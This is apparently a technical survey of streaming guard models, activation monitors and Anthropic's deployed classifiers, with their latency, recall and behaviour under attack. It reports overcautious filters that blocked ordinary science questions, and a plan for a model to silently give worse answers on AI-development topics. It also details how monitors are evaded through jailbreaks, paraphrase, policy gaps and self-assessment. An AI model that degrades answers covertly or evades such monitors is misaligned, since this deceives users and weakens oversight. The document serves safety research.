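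The kind of harm also matters. *AERIC* (2026) tests forecasts on implicit harm, such as a polite and supportive reply that drifts towards unsafe medical advice. Its monitor reads the generator's activations at each token. One part estimates whether harmful text is about to begin, another lowers the score if the reply looks cautious or supportive, and a third measures how far the reply has moved from safe answers to the same kind of prompt. The first part's training data contained overtly harmful text, so the test also shows how well the forecast carries over to subtler cases.

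With Qwen3-8B as the generator, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.86 on a dataset of harmful advice but only 0.71 on DiaSafety, a dataset of conversations in which safety depends on context. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream did slightly worse on both, with 0.82 and 0.68.

*AERIC* also sets its threshold so that the monitor fires on at most 10% of safe examples in held-out data. At that threshold, the monitor fired within the first 64 tokens on 64% of HarmBench requests when Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and on 47% when a Gemma model did. The remaining requests may not all be misses, because the generator may have refused some of them. Calculating the monitor's recall would require knowing which answers were harmful.

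## Guard models that read the answer as it is written

A guard model reads the text and compares it with a policy that lists prohibited content. Its verdict doesn't depend on how confident the generator is or on whether a second model would have written something else. This helps with the phishing email from earlier sections, where the lowest top-1 probability was 0.91. If the guard reads a request for a phishing email followed by "Your account has been suspended. Click the link below", it has strong evidence of harm, however predictable the words were.

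Most guard models check finished answers, but chat services usually display words as the model generates them. To protect the user, a guard then has to classify unfinished text and flag any harmful part before it appears on the screen. Developers can speed up the classification, delay the display, or do both.

### A label for every token

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, describe two kinds of guard built from Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. One reads finished text. The other, Qwen3Guard-Stream, gives a verdict after every token:

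1. The guard reads the user's prompt and labels it safe, controversial or unsafe. The operator's software can end the conversation at this point.
2. Each time the generator writes a token, the software passes it to the guard.
3. The guard processes only the new token and doesn't reread the earlier ones.
4. A small classifier on the guard's last layer calculates probabilities for the three labels, and another identifies the type of harm.
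5. If two tokens in a row come out as unsafe or controversial, the software flags the answer from the second one onward.

"Controversial" means that whether the text is harmful depends on the context or the operator's policy. The software treats such text as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

Reading each token only once saves a lot of computation. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues ran the finished-text guard on a growing answer by resubmitting the whole text every 32 tokens. For a 320-token answer, the guard reads 32 + 64 + … + 320 = 1,760 tokens. For a 3,200-token answer, it reads 161,600, about fifty times the length of the answer.

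The two-token rule filters out isolated errors. Suppose the guard wrongly flags one harmless token in a thousand as harmful, independently of the others. If a single flag triggered the alarm, 39% of harmless 500-token answers would trigger it. Requiring two flags in a row reduces that to about 0.05%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true benefit is smaller, but the rule delays a correct alarm by only one token.

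Training this guard requires a label for every token, and human annotators often disagree about single tokens. Zhao and colleagues therefore produced the labels automatically. They cut off each harmful answer after every token and had several language models continue each opening. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, a large language model judged the opening alone, without guessing what would follow. They marked the first token that failed both tests as the start of the harm and gave all later tokens the same label. The second test is needed because some models will write something harmful after almost any opening, so the first test alone would place the start too early.

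### How late the alarm comes

Zhao and colleagues measured the delay on two test sets. One contained 813 answers without reasoning, and Kavumba and colleagues later tested StreamGuard on it. The other contained 569 samples with both the model's reasoning and its final answer. Annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence. Zhao and colleagues dropped samples on which the annotators disagreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

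In nearly 86% of the 813 answers, the first flagged token fell inside the marked sentence. If the service displays every token immediately, the user has by then read everything before that sentence and part of the sentence itself. The figure doesn't show how much of the sentence the user has read. If a sentence names a substance and ends with the amount to use, a flag on the last word counts as a hit even though the user has the whole instruction.

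Some of the other alarms probably came too early. Kavumba and colleagues counted any alarm before the end of the sentence marked unsafe as on time, and by that measure the 8-billion-parameter version in strict mode was on time for 89.9% of answers. If both measurements used the same setting, about 4% of the answers set off the alarm before the unsafe sentence began. That is possible only when the first sentence is harmless, as it was in 9% of the answers. By this rough estimate, the alarm came too early in about four in ten of those answers.

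The guard had a harder time with reasoning. It detected unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 66.8% of the 569 samples, and in the other 190 or so it took longer or never detected it. At the usual three-quarters of a word per token, 128 tokens is close to 100 words, enough for a list of ingredients and the first steps. The delay matters less if the service hides the reasoning, because the software can still stop the final answer.

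Standard accuracy scores such as F1 don't reveal this delay, because they measure whether the guard's verdict is right, not how much the user has read by then. On a benchmark of reasoning text, the 8-billion-parameter streaming guard had an F1 score of 83.6, almost the same as the 84.0 of the version that reads finished text.

### Holding the text back

A service can hide each piece of text until the guard has approved it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, do this with short chunks:

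1. The generator writes into a hidden buffer, and the software cuts the text at punctuation marks. The average chunk has about ten tokens, so many "sentences" are really clauses.
2. When a chunk is complete, a guard with 4 billion parameters reads the user's request and all of the answer so far.
3. Meanwhile, the generator writes the next chunk.
4. If the guard approves, the finished chunk appears on the screen. If not, the software blocks or revises the answer.

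To estimate the delay, Yu and colleagues replayed stored answers, which averaged 160 tokens, in 16 chunks. Each check took 36 ms. If the generator pauses for every check, the delay is 16 × 36 = 576 ms. If it keeps writing during the checks, only the last one adds to the delay, which is then 36 ms. Both figures are for SentGuard, so the difference between them measures the benefit of working in parallel, not an advantage over other guards.

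The parallel arrangement works as long as writing a chunk takes longer than checking one. At 160 tokens per second, ten tokens take 62.5 ms to write, which is long enough for the guard to check them. At 320 tokens per second they take about 31 ms, so the guard falls slightly behind and the delay rises to 102.5 ms.

The user also has to wait for the first chunk, which these figures don't include. If the service shows nothing before a check, we can calculate that wait for a generator that writes 20 tokens per second.

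| Arrangement | Added to total time | First words appear after |
|---|---|---|
| Check the finished answer | 36 ms | 8.04 s |
| Pause after every chunk for a check | 576 ms | 0.54 s |
| Check each chunk while the generator writes the next | 36 ms | 0.54 s |

Hiding the text protects the user only if the guard recognises the harm before the software releases the chunk that contains it. Yu and colleagues compared how early several guards flagged unsafe answers on five benchmarks. These are averages of their results:

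| Guard | Unsafe answers flagged by the first sentence | By the second | By the sixth | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 80.1% | 90.5% | 97.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B) | 55.0% | 69.6% | 88.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3Guard for finished text (8B) | 69.7% | 77.9% | 92.6% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.5, with no special training | 54.2% | 66.3% | 90.5% | 17.8% |

A guard made for finished text can raise too many false alarms on partial text, as the third row shows. It flagged 45% of the safe responses on StreamSafe, a benchmark by Yu and colleagues that includes reasoning. SentGuard's training included many unfinished answers. On the WildGuardTest benchmark, SentGuard flagged 88.7% of unsafe answers by the second sentence, compared with 61.3% for a version trained only on complete answers.

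These scores count sentences from the start of the answer, not from where the harm begins. A guard could therefore do well by recognising a dangerous request and flagging any answer that doesn't begin with a refusal. There is some evidence that SentGuard doesn't do this, because StreamSafe pairs safe and unsafe responses to similar requests and SentGuard flagged only about 5% of the safe ones. But SentGuard's training data came from the same collection. The result on WildGuardTest is more convincing, since Yu and colleagues didn't create that benchmark. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 52.8% of unsafe answers there by the second sentence, with a similar rate of false alarms (4.0% against SentGuard's 4.5%).

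The buffer's length also limits what it can hide. If SentGuard recognises the harm three chunks late, the user has already seen the earlier chunks. A ten-token buffer would hide very little of the reasoning samples on which Qwen3Guard-Stream was slow. A 128-token buffer would hide much more, but at 20 tokens per second the user would wait more than six seconds for the first word.

### A streaming guard without token labels

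*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no token labels. The idea is that a guard for finished text must already gather evidence of harm as it reads, so its internal activations should show where that evidence appears. The method uses a sparse autoencoder to find it. This is a network that translates activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

The researchers run the guard on safe and unsafe samples, each with a single label for the whole text. For every feature, they record its highest activation in each sample and calculate

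score = (mean in unsafe samples − mean in safe samples) / (standard deviation in unsafe samples + standard deviation in safe samples).

They typically keep the 32 features with the highest scores. As the generator writes, the software multiplies each feature's activation at the current token by the feature's score and adds up the results. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the software stops the answer.

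For example, a feature that averages 3 in unsafe samples and 1 in safe ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, scores 2/2 = 1. A feature with the same averages but standard deviations of 4 scores 0.25, because its activation varies too much to be a reliable sign of harm.

Fang and colleagues report that their guard has a higher average F1 score than any other streaming guard they tested, by 6.4 points on prompts and 7.3 on answers. Much of this lead seems to come from testing Qwen3Guard-Stream in loose mode, since their results for it are within 1.5 points of the loose-mode results that Zhao and colleagues published. For the 4-billion-parameter version, strict mode scores higher on five of the six benchmarks and 0.2 points lower on the sixth, Aegis 2.0 answers.

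| F1 score | Qwen3Guard-Stream (4B), as Fang and colleagues report it | Qwen3Guard-Stream (4B), strict mode | NExT-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, average of three benchmarks | 83.8 | 90.7 | 90.8 |
| SafeRLHF answers | 63.7 | 67.6 | 88.8 |
| BeaverTails answers | 84.6 | 86.0 | 81.2 |
| Aegis 2.0 answers | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.9 |

NExT-Guard keeps a clear lead over strict mode only on SafeRLHF. Its features were chosen using samples from public safety benchmarks, so they may partly reflect how those benchmarks define harm. Even so, it is useful that NExT-Guard matches a guard trained on token labels without using any itself. An operator with a new policy could choose new features from labelled examples instead of retraining the guard.

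NExT-Guard may also time its alarms better than Qwen3Guard-Stream. Annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 answers where it was easy to locate. Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to react before that point, which fits the estimate above for answers that started harmlessly. Fang and colleagues think it reacts to isolated keywords. NExT-Guard's alarms were distributed across the answers much like the annotators' marks. This comparison doesn't show how often an alarm came at the right token, because the two distributions can match even when individual alarms and marks don't.

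### Rewinding and trying again: CARE

When SentGuard's check fails, the software may simply end the answer. The system in *CARE* goes back and tries to write a better one:

1. The software keeps the latest 40 tokens hidden from the user.
2. After every 20 new tokens, a guard model reads the request and the whole answer so far, including the hidden part.
3. If the guard finds the answer unsafe, the software deletes the 40 hidden tokens and restores the generator to its earlier state.
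4. The software shows the generator its own draft and asks for a brief self-criticism that starts "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized".
5. The criticism goes into the answer, and the generator continues from there until the 40-token buffer is full again.
6. The guard checks the new text. After five failed attempts, the software lets the generator continue anyway.

With these settings, the guard usually checks each token twice before the user sees it. The second check includes at least 20 tokens of later text, which helps when a phrase is harmful only because of what follows it.

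The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and prompts from BeaverTails. The quality score is based on comparisons with GPT-4o's answers. The wait is the average number of tokens the user waits for, including the first 40. Contrastive decoding, one of the alternatives, lowers the probability of tokens that an uncensored version of the model favours.

| Method | Harmful answers | Quality | Wait (tokens) |
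|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding at every token | 6.55% | 0.01 | – |
| Rewind, then contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.7 |
| Rewind, then sample again | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.2 |
| Rewind, then continue from the apology phrase | 6.09% | 55.24 | 54.2 |
| Rewind, then self-criticism | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.1 |

Without any intervention, 12.28% of the answers were harmful. The first two rows show that applying contrastive decoding at every token made the answers useless, but applying it only after an alarm did far less damage. Sampling again helped little, probably because the generator produced the same kind of answer. The fixed apology alone provided most of the benefit of self-criticism, and replacing it with "...wait" worked about as well.

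The rate of harmful answers doesn't show how many the trigger missed, because the same model acted as both guard and judge. If a harmful answer got past the guard, the judge would normally count it as safe too. Nearly all of the remaining 4.53% must therefore be answers that the guard flagged but the generator failed to fix in five attempts. The rewinding methods also have an advantage over decoding without a trigger, because they can keep trying until the judge's verdict changes.

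Zhao and colleagues ran a more independent test, using Qwen3Guard-Stream as the trigger in CARE and two other models as judges. The generator, Qwen3-4B, answered prompts designed to get round safety training.

| Mode and judge | Safe answers without CARE | Safe answers with CARE |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, judged by Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 85.7% |
| No reasoning, judged by WildGuard | 64.7% | 95.7% |
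| With reasoning, judged by Qwen3-235B | 43.8% | 72.0% |
| With reasoning, judged by WildGuard | 59.0% | 88.9% |

Both judges found far fewer unsafe answers with CARE, but they differed on how many remained. Without reasoning, 14.3% of the answers were still unsafe according to one judge and 4.3% according to the other. These figures combine answers in which the guard never fired with answers in which it fired but the intervention failed. To separate the two, we would need to know whether the guard fired in each unsafe answer.

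*CARE* acknowledges that the intervention never starts if an attack fools the guard, and that a harmful answer can still reach the user if the attempts run out. For the second case, it suggests switching to a firm refusal. This would be a simple change, but it would also block harmless answers that the guard had flagged by mistake.

Allowing more attempts didn't help much. With a 20-token buffer, the share of harmful answers levelled off at about 4.5%, even with up to 28 attempts. Larger buffers lowered it to about 1%, probably because a short rewind can't undo an early mistake. If the model agrees to help in its first ten tokens and the guard fires at token 100, a 20-token rewind returns only to token 80, which leaves the agreement in place.

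The examples in *CARE* suggest that users can notice the process, although the paper describes it as invisible to them. In one example, the model is asked about people who fake car accidents for money. It begins to describe how they stage one, stops mid-sentence, apologises, and turns to advice for drivers. The final answer still contains the apology after the harmful text has been removed. In another example, the model apologises three times.

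### Intervening only once

SafeNudge (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) also changes the text that the model continues from, but it fires only once per answer. This limits the delay and the number of interruptions, but the trigger can't fire again if the model later returns to the harmful subject. Kim and colleagues' SafeRemind also inserts only one reminder, but it worked better when they allowed more.

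*CARE* tests a version of its system that rewinds only once, after the first alarm, and then applies contrastive decoding to the rest of the answer without further checks.

| Strength of contrastive decoding | Harmful answers, repeated checks | Harmful answers, one intervention | Quality, repeated checks | Quality, one intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.76% | 10.72% | 56.93 | 57.31 |
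| 0.50 | 9.17% | 9.53% | 57.70 | 57.78 |
| 0.75 | 7.32% | 9.57% | 54.53 | 51.02 |
| 1.00 | 4.57% | 3.54% | 49.63 | 45.41 |

A single intervention was safer only at full strength, where it also lowered quality the most. That result doesn't apply to SafeNudge, because the contrastive decoding used here continues to the end of the answer, whereas a nudge is one piece of text that the model may later ignore.

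The once-only version also appears to be faster, with an average wait of about 40 tokens. But the first buffer alone takes 40, so this average seems to exclude the wait for the rewind.

### Reading the generator instead of its text

A monitor can also read the generator's hidden states, the internal activations used to calculate the next token. TrajGuard, presented at the ACL conference in 2026, and *AERIC*, introduced in the previous section, both do this during generation.

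The main practical advantage of a monitor that reads the generator's hidden states is that it needs less computation than a guard model. The generator calculates those states anyway, so the monitor needs only a small network to read them, while a guard model processes every token with its own billions of parameters. *AERIC* reports 2.34% added latency for its monitor and 79.40% for a streaming guard. SentGuard's results suggest that running the guard in parallel could hide much of that delay, although the operator would still have to pay for the guard's computation.

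Hidden states may also contain information that the text doesn't yet show. This could help detect implicit harm, where no single phrase looks alarming. But in the comparison described earlier, *AERIC*'s monitor was only slightly better than Qwen3Guard-Stream.

A monitor that reads a model's activations needs access to them, which commercial interfaces rarely provide, and a monitor built for one model usually won't work on another. Anthropic can use probes of this kind because it controls its own models, and the next section covers them. A text guard can check answers from any model, including one that a customer has fine-tuned.

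### Harm that each kind misses

A text guard can miss harm that its policy doesn't cover. Qwen3Guard's policy has eight categories for answers, including violence, illegal acts, self-harm, personal information and copyright. None covers insecure code, so a database function that lets an attacker delete customer records falls outside the policy. Mistaken medical advice has no category either, although the self-harm category includes dangerous activities. The guard may not flag an answer that recommends ice water for a seizure in a calm, helpful tone.

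A guard model can also miss harm that depends on how someone uses the text. Suppose a fraudster, without mentioning phishing, asks for a notice telling bank customers to confirm their details. The answer could be identical to a notice that a real bank would send. A faster guard or a larger buffer wouldn't help, because the conversation contains no evidence of the fraud. The generator's hidden states are unlikely to help either, since the generator received the same request.

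Zhao and colleagues also warn that paraphrased or obscured text may get past their guard, and that the streaming version may be less reliable with ambiguous phrases early in an answer, or in languages with little training data. The smallest streaming guard had an F1 score of 76.1 on English answers in strict mode, and averaged 68.8 in a group of eight less common languages.

Hidden states may help a monitor handle disguised wording, because the generator has to represent the meaning of what it writes even when the words conceal it. But the monitor can detect only differences that are present in those states. If a coding model represents secure and insecure functions in much the same way, a monitor will struggle to tell them apart. CREST, which also relies on activations, reduced insecure code only slightly.

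Fine-tuning the model could also cause a monitor trained on the original model's activations to miss an instruction that a text guard would still recognise. Running both would protect against some of these failures, as long as the guard and the monitor miss different answers. If each misses 10% of harmful answers, 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both miss the same answers.

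## Classifiers on Anthropic's deployed models

Anthropic protects its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model by running a guard model and a probe together. It developed this design in stages and published each stage's compute use, refusal rate and results under attack. The system has a much narrower purpose than Qwen3Guard. It screens only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the phishing email from earlier sections would pass even if the system worked perfectly.

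### Separate checks on prompts and answers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. They reasoned that someone without scientific training would need detailed answers to many questions to make a weapon, and couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten would help them very little.

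They built the system as follows:

1. The developers write a constitution, a list of rules in plain language that says which content the model may and may not provide. High-school chemistry is allowed, for example, but purifying restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers of both kinds. Software then translates them, paraphrases them and adds known jailbreaks, to make the examples more varied.
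3. Two language models train on these examples. One learns to classify prompts and the other to classify answers.
4. In use, the answer classifier gives a new score after every token. If a score passes the threshold, the software stops the answer.

Like StreamGuard, the answer classifier forecasts whether the complete answer will be harmful. But its input doesn't include the prompt, so the prompt classifier also has to block requests for answers that nobody could understand without the prompt.

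Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system, and their best-known results come from different ones.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Test | Human attackers, over 3,000 hours | Automated tests with new jailbreaks |
| Result | No strategy answered all ten weapons questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model | Over 95% of attempts refused, compared with 14% without classifiers |
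| Refusals | Far more than the later version | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Extra computation | – | 23.7% |

Human testers spent thousands of hours on the prototype, so their results don't apply to the version with the low refusal rate. The prototype refused many more harmless requests, which makes any system harder to break.

One attacker seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag.

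### Reading the exchange as a whole

Attackers later found ways to get harmful answers that look harmless to anyone who hasn't read the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. It checks the prompt first, then each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. The existing prompt classifier already did this well without special training.

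Attacks of this kind usually make the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on the GPQA Diamond science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore receive wrong instructions. But the difference between the two scores is worrying because it suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces the model's capability even less.

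To compare the designs, Anthropic paid people to try to bypass them and get answers to eight weapons questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to at least six of the eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The attackers found 13 such strategies in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier.

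That is about half as many per attempt, but chance could explain the difference. If the two systems were equally hard to break, about a quarter of such comparisons would favour the new one by at least this much. The time attackers needed is further evidence for the new design. Four strategies got all eight questions answered against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

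The exchange classifier also needed 50% more computation than the separate classifiers, because a larger model now read every answer.

### Escalating instead of refusing

Cunningham and colleagues reduce compute by running a lightweight classifier on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on what the first flags.

This arrangement also lets the designer set the first classifier's threshold low enough to catch almost everything harmful, along with a lot that is harmless. A false alarm only sends the exchange to a second classifier, which takes a little computation and usually goes unnoticed by the user. If a flag meant a refusal, every false alarm would deny a user an answer, so the designer would have to set the threshold higher and accept more misses.

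The table shows the effect on a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The numbers are invented, but the shares flagged are close to the real ones.

| Arrangement | Harmful exchanges stopped | Harmless exchanges refused |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap classifier alone, high threshold | 70 | 500 |
| Cheap classifier alone, low threshold | 98 | 55,000 |
| Cheap classifier with low threshold, then the expensive one | 93 | 500 |

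In the system that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system refused 0.05%. If the first stage had refused everything it flagged, the system would have refused about 110 times as much traffic.

As in *FreoStream*, the second check can't catch what the first one missed, so the whole system's recall can't exceed that of the first check. In the invented example, two harmful exchanges stay below the low threshold and get through.

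The compute required also depends mainly on the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues first used two language models, the smaller of which took about a third as much compute to run as the larger. The smaller model screened all traffic and escalated about 10% of it to the larger. If running the larger model on everything takes 1 unit of compute, this arrangement takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of which goes to the first stage. Replacing the smaller model with a probe, which takes almost no compute, and escalating 5.5% of traffic reduces the total to about 0.055 units, an eighth as much.

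OpenAI's monitors also have two stages. As Cunningham and colleagues describe them, a fast classifier determines whether the content concerns biology, and a stronger one that uses more compute runs only if it does. The second classifier makes the harder judgement, such as distinguishing a student's homework from a weapons project. But the first would miss a dangerous request whose wording hides the subject, whereas Anthropic trains its first stage to recognise jailbreaks as well.

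### Training the probe

Only the probe screens the 94.5% of traffic that stays below the first threshold. It multiplies the generator's activations at every layer by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for each token. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, this would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

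The training examples have one label for the whole exchange, which causes a problem for a probe that must judge unfinished text. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, but one then turns to weapons. Ordinary training would label the paragraph harmful in one example and harmless in the other, so the probe would learn to give it a 50% probability of being harmful. Zhao and colleagues avoided this in Qwen3Guard by labelling every token.

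Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's contribution to the training loss by e^score. If the probe gives the shared paragraph a score of −4 and the dangerous passage +3, a token in the dangerous passage counts e^7, or about 1,100, times as much as one in the shared paragraph. The shared paragraph then has almost no influence on training, and the probe can keep scoring it as harmless. The same weighting heavily penalises a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange, because one false alarm during use is enough to interrupt the answer.

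The probe also averages its scores over 16 tokens during training, for the same reason that Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two flags in a row. In use, a running average that gives recent tokens more weight serves the same purpose.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the attack success rate against the probe was about 1.4%, lower than the smaller language model's and almost as low as the larger one's. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger model worked better than either alone. It also worked better than combining the two language models, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the larger model's than the smaller model's were. Running a guard and a monitor together should have the same benefit if they miss different answers.

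The test probably overstates somewhat how well the probe works, because it reused old attacks and nobody was trying to evade the probe itself. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the language models did, and scientists are the most likely to trigger a weapons filter by accident.

In the final system, the score for an escalated exchange is

0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the classifier's score.

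The second stage therefore still depends on the probe, whose score counts slightly more than the classifier's. If the probe's score is 4, the classifier's must be below about −4.9 for the total to be negative.

### Cost, refusals and attacks

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a trial that did not affect the answers users received. The table compares the final system with the earlier designs.

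| System | Computation, relative to separate classifiers | Real queries refused | Attempts by attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two stages, both language models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Two stages, starting with the probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

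If the separate classifiers here added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, as in the 2025 paper, the final system would add only about 0.8%.

Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused 0.05% of queries, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by their own version of the separate classifiers. The two designs in between refused fewer queries than the final one. The paper's comparison with 0.38% for the 2025 system overstates the improvement, suggesting a sevenfold drop. The 0.38 in the 2025 paper was also an increase over a model without classifiers, not a refusal rate.

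Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no strategy that answered all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities is very uncertain because attackers found only one. If the final system were as easy to break as the separate classifiers, attackers would do this badly about one time in seven.

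The paid attackers also failed to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and a lot of effort. The same could happen to the final system. A count of successful strategies also doesn't show what share of real harmful requests the classifiers catch, because most people who make such requests aren't professional attackers.

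### A weaker model takes over: Claude Fable 5

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic introduced its current filtering system earlier in 2026. In June, the company extended its filters to more subjects and changed the intervention they trigger.

Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners. Fable 5, which has the same weights, went to the general public with extra classifiers. The system card, *Claude Fable 5* (2026), lists the subjects that trigger these classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of advanced AI, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output.

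When one of these classifiers fires in Anthropic's apps, an older, less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at release) answers instead, and the user sees which model answered. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but developers can choose to have the older model answer. The classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons remain in place.

With this milder intervention, a biologist whose harmless question sets off the classifier in the app still gets an answer, though not the best one. Anthropic acknowledges that it prioritized robustness and coverage over precision to release Fable 5 sooner. On cybersecurity tests, the system performed about as well as Opus 4.8, which suggests that the classifiers fired on most of the tasks. A request that gets past them is answered by Fable 5, which is much better at hacking than Opus 4.8, though Anthropic describes its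 cyber safeguards as extremely difficult to break.

Anthropic said the handover would happen in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Natural20's *Mythos 5 just got released*. That isn't directly comparable with the weapons classifiers' refusal rate of 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries. At that rate, a ten-query session would have about a 0.5% chance of a refusal. Fable's 5% limit is ten times higher, which is plausible for filters that cover whole fields such as cybersecurity.

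Within hours of the release, users complained that harmless questions set off the filters. ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered them with standard cancer terminology. The day after the release, the writer at Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and was handed over to the older model, though Fable answered the question normally soon afterwards. These cases show that the filters could fire on ordinary science, but not how often they did. The 5% figure doesn't show this either, because it includes both unnecessary and correct handovers.

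### The dispute over silent degradation

At first, Anthropic treated requests that appeared to concern the development of advanced AI models differently from others. Instead of handing these requests over to Opus, Fable 5 would give a worse answer without telling the user. The original system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists rewriting the prompt and shifting the model's activations among the methods for doing this.

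Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It pointed out that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and that the classifiers were too narrow to affect most AI research. Hiding a filter's interventions also has a practical advantage, because an attacker who sees one can learn which wording to change.

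The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile". According to Understanding AI, critics feared that academic researchers could no longer measure the model's abilities or use it for public-interest research. Lambert also argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is itself misaligned.

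Their objection about measurement is hard to answer. Users can count and report a filter's mistakes, as Unutmaz did, when it refuses a request or names a substitute model. If it silently makes an answer worse, they can't tell whether the filter raised a false alarm or the question is hard for the model. The developer then loses its main outside source of information about unnecessary interventions, and published tests of the model may be measuring the filter's effects.

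Anthropic backed down the day after the release. It now sends requests about developing advanced AI to Opus visibly, like the others, and it corrected the system card on 11 June. The trigger still covers the same subject, so false alarms are now visible but not necessarily rarer.

Anthropic also steers answers for other purposes. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers that can lead the system to adjust in real time how Claude interprets a prompt, to prevent harmful output.

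### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

The classifiers described so far act before or during an answer. Anthropic also monitors conversations afterwards, and its plan for protecting models that could help people make weapons includes both kinds of check. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a new form of this monitoring called self-assessment, which had been running since June on every model from Fable 5 onward.

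According to Business Today, after Claude finishes its answer, it writes a short assessment of the conversation that is hidden from the user. The assessment can include the reason for a flag, the type of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused. Anthropic uses it to choose which conversations to investigate. The assessment doesn't block anything, so if a harmful answer gets past the real-time classifiers, the user has already received it by the time Claude flags it.

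On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The reported false-positive rate is 1%. The 78% would be the recall only if the more expensive classifier had caught every harmful conversation. The next section discusses this limitation.

A false-positive rate of 1% would be high for a classifier that blocks answers. It is 20 times the share of queries that the weapons classifiers refused, although the first rate is per conversation and the second is per query. The rate is easier to accept for a classifier that only logs conversations, because a false alarm takes an investigator's time but doesn't block the user's answer. The user may still lose some privacy, since Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for investigation.

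Self-assessment can use the complete conversation, but its main weakness is that the model checks itself. If a user has convinced Claude that a request for dangerous information comes from a safety inspector, Claude may still believe this when it writes the assessment. *CARE* had a similar problem when the same model acted as guard and judge. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment may miss harm, especially when users try to get round it.

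Conversations in which Claude refused are probably the easiest to flag, because Claude has already detected the danger. If they make up much of the 78%, the share flagged is lower among conversations in which Claude helped, which matter most. Each assessment can record whether Claude refused, so Anthropic could calculate the two shares separately.

### Eleven months without the filters

A classifier can also miss harm because nobody has switched it on. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed that its blocking classifiers had not been running on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that none of this traffic was covered from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with the classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access,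 and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so there was no record of flagged conversations to review. An operator who looked only at the number of alarms would have seen nothing wrong.

The contractors were not a low-risk group either. Outside companies vetted them, and Anthropic found that many of these companies couldn't have screened out someone who wanted to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic also wrote that such a person could probably have found work at one of these companies, for example as a red-teamer, who tries to get harmful answers out of the model.

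To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person had sent during those months and flag harmful biological content. It classified 1,197 transcripts as high-risk:

| Source of the transcript | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | – |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30 red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random |
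| Other | 62 | All 62 |

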